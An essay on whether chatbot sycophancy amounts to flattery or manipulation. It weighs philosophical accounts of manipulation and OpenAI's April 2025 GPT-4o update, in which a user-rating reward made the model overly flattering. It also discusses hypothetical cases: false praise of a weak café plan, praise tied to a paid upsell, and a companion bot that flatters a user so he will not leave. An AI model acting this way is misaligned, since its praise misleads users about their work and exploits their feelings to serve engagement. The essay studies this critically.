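Dana praised Omar's talk because she wanted him to approve her budget. A chatbot that praised the same talk would have no such motive. Flattery seems to need a flatterer who wants the other person's favour, and people disagree about whether a language model wants anything. Du and colleagues treat motive as the basic difference between human and machine sycophancy. They argue that people flatter deliberately to get ahead, while a model has no interests of its own to advance and flatters because of its training data, optimisation objectives and developers' design choices.

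Human flatterers and models also behave differently in conversation. A skilled human flatterer steers the talk towards subjects that invite a compliment, or endorses an opinion before the other person has finished giving it. A model's flattery looks more habitual than planned. According to Du and colleagues, a model mostly approves of opinions that users have already revealed. It may also drop an objection as soon as the user pushes back, even if the user has offered no new argument.

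Some models do have something like a goal. A company can instruct a chatbot to sell subscriptions, and if the chatbot praises customers to get them to buy, it resembles Dana fairly closely. The ordinary case is harder. Omar asks a chatbot for an opinion of his talk, and it overpraises the talk even though it has no instructions to please him. One could say that nobody has manipulated Omar, because manipulation requires an intention. One could also say that the model has, because not caring about his reasons is enough, or that the company behind the model has, because it is the one that gains.

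### If manipulation takes an intention

Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to lead someone away from what the manipulator considers ideal for that person. If a model has no view about what a user ought to believe, it can't be trying to do this. Its praise may be false and may harm the user, but on this account it isn't manipulation.

Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that this approach excuses too many people. He imagines a man named Egon, who thinks that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve Egon's interests. Egon lies to people and plays on their emotions, but by his own standards he never leads them astray, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates them. Barnhill had earlier described an extreme narcissist, Maria, who has no opinion about what is ideal for anyone else. Werner objects that, in general, the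 less someone cares about the people he influences, the less likely he is to count as a manipulator on Noggle's account, though most people would expect the opposite.

A chatbot with no view about what is good for Omar resembles Maria in this respect. If it seems wrong to excuse her, perhaps having no ideals shouldn't excuse a chatbot either. But excusing Maria is odd mainly because she uses other people to satisfy her many desires. Her case suggests that a manipulator needn't have ideals for his victim, but it doesn't show that he needn't want anything.

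Werner also describes cases in which Noggle's account seems to classify the wrong people as manipulators. Sometimes Egon can't suppress a flash of sympathy and treats someone honestly, though he is convinced that this isn't ideal for them. On Noggle's account, that is when he would be manipulating them. The same could happen with a chatbot, if a chatbot can have ideals. Suppose training had given one the view that everybody should be proud of everything they write. Its gushing praise would then be sincere, and Noggle's account would classify an occasional honest criticism as manipulation.

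Noggle accepts that it is hard to tell from outside whether someone is manipulating, and he hopes that people will examine their own motives. Omar could ask the chatbot to do that, but its answer would come from the same training as the compliment.

To get round this problem, Noggle later suggested, in a 2018 paper, judging individuals by their own ideals but using objective standards for questions of public policy, such as whether health professionals should be allowed to use nudges (small changes in how they present a choice). Werner objects that this leaves two uses of the word "manipulation" with no systematic link between them. Still, the division suits chatbots well. Whether a company should offer millions of people a product that overpraises their work is a policy question, and people can answer it without knowing the model's intentions. They do need a standard for how much praise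 the work deserves, which SyPr is meant to supply.

Werner objects to relying on an objective standard alone, because a person could then count as manipulating a friend by moving her towards an attitude that both of them, after serious reflection, sincerely consider ideal. This is hardly a worry when a chatbot praises a wrong answer in chemistry, but it is more of one when the chatbot praises a poem, since the user and the chatbot's developers might both think that beginners need a lot of encouragement, and a researcher with a rubric might disagree.

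### If carelessness is enough

Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence looks more promising, because a model doesn't need bad intentions to be careless about whether its praise shows people any reasons. Klenk adds that the carelessness needn't be conscious.

Much machine praise is careless in this way. If a chatbot would have called Omar's talk superb whatever its quality, its praise doesn't show him any reason to be pleased with the talk. But Klenk's definition also requires an aim to get someone to do, think or feel something. A defender could say that training has given the model such an aim, since the model produces the kinds of reply that earned high ratings, and people give high ratings to replies that please them. A sceptic would answer that tending to please people isn't the same as aiming to please them, just as a comfortable chair doesn't aim at comfort. Klenk's account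 therefore makes the motive much less important but doesn't quite remove it.

In 2021 Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable, in principle, to influence people without manipulating them. Most artificial intelligence at the time couldn't grasp causes, he wrote, let alone reasons, so it could hardly aim to reveal reasons to anyone. Language models have made this argument much less convincing. A current chatbot can tell Omar that his third chart contradicts his conclusion, which gives him a reason to change the chart, whatever the chatbot understands. The argument would also implausibly imply that a machine's accurate criticism is as manipulative as its flattery.

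Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means statements made without concern for the truth. A liar must have a view about the truth to contradict it, as Dana does in case A, where she thinks the talk was poor. A chatbot could call the talk superb without having any opinion of it, and Frankfurt's term describes this better than "lying" does.

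In the same chapter, Klenk also asks what it takes for a person to be manipulated, and answers that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. If Iago had turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would still have had the same complaint about how he came to believe that his wife was unfaithful. If a bad dream had convinced him instead, his story would be just as tragic, but nobody would say that he had been manipulated. On this view, technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no agency or intentions.

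This avoids the question of what the model wants, but it requires finding an injustice. Suppose a woman leaves her job because a chatbot enthusiastically praised her business plan. She could say that she was entitled to an honest assessment from a product sold as an adviser, and Klenk thinks the injustice need not be large. But a driver is also entitled to a satnav that works, and if his sends him to the wrong town, he will call it faulty, not manipulative. Explaining the difference probably requires saying either that the praise influenced her through her hopes, which a wrong direction doesn't do, or that somebody stood to gain from it.

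### The flatterer who doesn't know his reasons

Eylon and Heyd argue that a flatterer's praise gives the listener no knowledge. They add in a footnote that a flatterer who doesn't know why he behaves as he does is similarly unreliable.

A waiter who has worked for tips for twenty years might tell nearly every table that they have chosen very well. He thinks he is just being friendly, and he would be hurt if anyone called him a flatterer. But over the years the compliments have brought him larger tips, and the habit has stuck. A diner deciding whether to order the fish learns nothing from his praise, whether or not he is flattering on purpose.

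The point about reliability also applies to language models. In the SyPr tests, models' praise hardly varied with what people deserved, so people learn little from it, whether or not the model has a motive. But unreliability alone can't make something flattery. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos light is unreliable and its readings are pleasing, but it flatters people only figuratively.

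Unlike the scale, the waiter gives compliments because they have earned him tips, even though he doesn't know this is the reason. A model that overpraised users only because the text it learned from is full of polite exaggeration would be more like the scale. If it overpraises them because its training rewarded replies that people liked, it is more like the waiter, since the effect of the praise on listeners explains why it is given. But the waiter benefits from his tips, while the model gets nothing. The footnote therefore supports saying that machine praise can be as worthless as a flatterer's and can arise in much the same way, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is trying to win the user's favour.

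How a model came to overpraise people is partly a historical question, and in one case the developer has answered it in some detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but that users got a model that was "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Flattery was therefore only part of the problem, and OpenAI doesn't say in either account how large a part it was.

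After a chatbot model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal replies written by people or other models. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

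The company thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI called these findings an early assessment.

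Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model because it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

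By Sunday 27 April there was clearly a problem with the model's behaviour. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to people's long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it retired GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

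OpenAI's explanation makes GPT-4o more like the waiter than the bathroom scale, because users rewarded replies that pleased them and training made such replies more common. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which says only that the feedback "likely" amplified the change, so the thumbs-up signal may not be the only cause. OpenAI's first account also called the replies "disingenuous", a word normally used for people who don't mean what they say. Part of the dispute is whether a model can be disingenuous in that sense.

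### Does the motive belong to the company?

A company that sells access to a chatbot wants people to like the chatbot and keep using it. If the model's praise helps with that, the company has an ordinary human motive for the praise, and the model might be just its instrument. The department store in Chan and Sengupta's experiments similarly flattered people to attract customers, using a leaflet that had no motives of its own.

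However, somebody at a real store would have written the compliment to please readers, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote GPT-4o's compliments. The company chose a reward signal that it expected to make the model more helpful, and the flattery was a side effect. Klenk suggests asking why a product's designers chose a feature, for instance whether a meditation app sends reminders to show people that they have reason to meditate or only to keep them using the app. By that standard, OpenAI's introduction of the thumbs-up signal doesn't look manipulative. Releasing the model is harder to defend, because by then the company's own testers had warned it, and it set the warning aside on the grounds that users liked the result.

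A company's response once it learns of the flattery is better evidence of its motive. An employer who discovers that his sales staff flatter customers, and says nothing because sales are up, has adopted their flattery as a way to sell. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This counts against the idea that it wanted a flattering model for profit, though a company might also withdraw an embarrassing product to protect its reputation. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the things OpenAI needs to do (OpenAI, 2025).

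The company's motive can't explain every case either. OpenAI has released models that anyone can download and run on their own equipment. If Omar ran one of these at home and it overpraised his talk, OpenAI would earn nothing from the conversation and wouldn't know it had happened, but he would have the same false belief as a paying customer. One could argue that the motive influenced the model earlier, when the company trained it to be likeable, but that connection is rather weak.

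This third answer works best when the praise benefits the company fairly directly and people at the company know it does. Whether that is so depends on exactly what the chatbot says and when, so it helps to look at particular replies.

### "Great question"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, and it begins its answer with "Great question!" The question is unremarkable, so the praise is false if taken literally, but hardly anyone takes it that way. Eylon and Heyd say that people don't expect mere politeness to be true, because it is conventional, and a stock phrase of this kind is a convention like "Dear Sir". An adult who has used a chatbot for a week probably doesn't form a false belief about her question.

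She has nothing to refuse either, since the chatbot hasn't asked for anything. The phrase might still make her like the chatbot a little more, as the leaflet did for the store. If she trusted its answer about eggs more as a result, that would be a small mistake, and Noggle could count the phrase as manipulation if somebody had put it there for that purpose. Otherwise it is only a stock phrase. It does more harm to a child who believes it, and it makes sincere praise harder to give when somebody does ask a great question.

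### The weak business plan

A woman asks a chatbot to assess her plan for a café. To cover the rent, she would have to sell 900 coffees a day in a town of 4,000 people. The chatbot calls the plan exceptionally well thought out and says she has a real instinct for business.

This is the closest of these replies to case A. She now has false beliefs about the plan's merit and her own talent. She may also believe that the chatbot weighed up the plan and was impressed. If she thinks the chatbot is neutral, as people in Hedrih's account did, she will discount its praise less than she would a friend's. She is under no pressure, because she can close the window and nobody will be disappointed if she keeps her job.

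Whether this praise is manipulation depends on which account one accepts. On Noggle's 1996 account, it is only very bad advice unless the model was pursuing some goal and had a view of what she should believe. On Klenk's, it is manipulation if the model can be said to aim at pleasing her. By an objective standard, it is manipulation simply because it moved her beliefs away from the truth.

To check whether the chatbot could have found the flaw, she could start a new conversation, present the plan as a competitor's and ask for its weaknesses. If the chatbot immediately brings up the 900 coffees, it was able to find the flaw but praised her plan anyway, which would suggest that it was fitting its verdict to the person asking. If it praises the competitor's plan too, it may just be poor at arithmetic or at judging cafés.

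### The paid upgrade

A student asks a chatbot for comments on her essay, which is good. The chatbot tells her so and adds that writers at her level often get more out of the paid version.

This resembles case B. She has no false belief about the essay's merit, but she could be wrong about the motive if she thinks she is reading an assessment when it is partly an advertisement. The money goes to the company, so we can tell who gains without asking what the model wants. The phrase "at your level" also ties the compliment to the purchase, much as Cheney tied his compliment to the president's policies in Barnhill's example. If writers at her level pay, declining is slightly deflating.

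That is about the only downside of refusing. The student can ignore a line of text, whereas Omar had to refuse Dana in person. The pressure would increase if the chatbot told the student that it had greatly enjoyed working with her and would be very sorry to stop at the free limit.

An outsider could test the praise by submitting bad essays. If they receive the same compliment and the same offer, the chatbot is acting like a salesman, and its praise is no evidence that her essay is good. If only good essays receive the compliment, the chatbot is more like the scrupulous Dana. The company could fix most of the remaining problem by showing the offer separately and labelling it as an advertisement.

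In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't benefit them. That rules out praising users to sell them an upgrade, but it is a statement of intent, and the company's shareholders may have other intentions.

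### The companion who doesn't want you to go

Companion chatbots play a friend or partner. A man tells one at half past midnight that he should go to bed. The chatbot replies that he is the most fascinating person it has ever talked to and that the evening will feel empty without him.

This could give him several false beliefs. He may think that the chatbot has an evening, which it doesn't, or that it says this only to him, when it may say the same to everybody. If he believes that it admires him and will miss him, he is wrong, or at least has no good reason to believe it. But he may believe none of this, know that he is talking to a program, and still feel that it would be unkind to leave.

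Here, unlike in the other examples, the praise itself makes refusal harder. The man is trying to leave, and the compliment turns leaving into a rejection of someone who has just been nice to him. Omar was in the same position in case C. If the man thinks it best to go to sleep but stays for another hour, he has acted against his better judgement, and Noggle's later Mistake Account describes the episode well.

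The Mistake Account still defines manipulation as an attempt, so someone must have been attempting something. The timing of a compliment can be evidence of an attempt. A compliment halfway through the evening might be ordinary friendliness, but one given as someone is leaving can do little except delay them. Omar could only guess why Dana spoke when she did, but a researcher could compare thousands of chatbot conversations and measure whether praise becomes more frequent when users say goodbye. If it does, and if the company rewarded longer conversations in training, the compliments can be traced fairly directly to the company's interest. The people who set up the training may never have thought about bedtime, but once they had seen the data, they would have a hard time calling the pattern an accident.

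Warm words at parting can also be innocent. People say them to each other, and a model that learned from human conversation would do the same. "I enjoyed this, sleep well" is praise of a sort, and it makes leaving easier.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a rule against it was not enough to prevent it. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even if they think of it as a companion. The section has "root" authority, which means no developer or user can override it. Under the Spec, a business that built a companion on one of OpenAI's models therefore could not instruct it to plead with people to keep talking at bedtime.

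The most recent revision is dated 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, describes a document reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Honesty covers the inflated verdict on the café, and human agency seems to cover the companion's goodbye. General values give less help with a stock "great question", which is more a matter of style.

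The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should not flatter people, and should not try to increase their engagement or their reliance on it when this isn't in their real interest. It treats manipulation separately, as influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. It allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant, so the deserved compliment to the student would be acceptable as a comment on her essay but not as a reason to buy an upgrade. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This is close to Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test, except that the influencer applies it to itself.

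Both companies' rules concern what the model does to people, so a developer can follow them without deciding whether a model wants anything. But the rules don't specify how many compliments are too many, and the companies have to work that out in training. On the day OpenAI published its revised Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers and use less "overly flattering language". The change applied to people using the free version or the Go plan. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.
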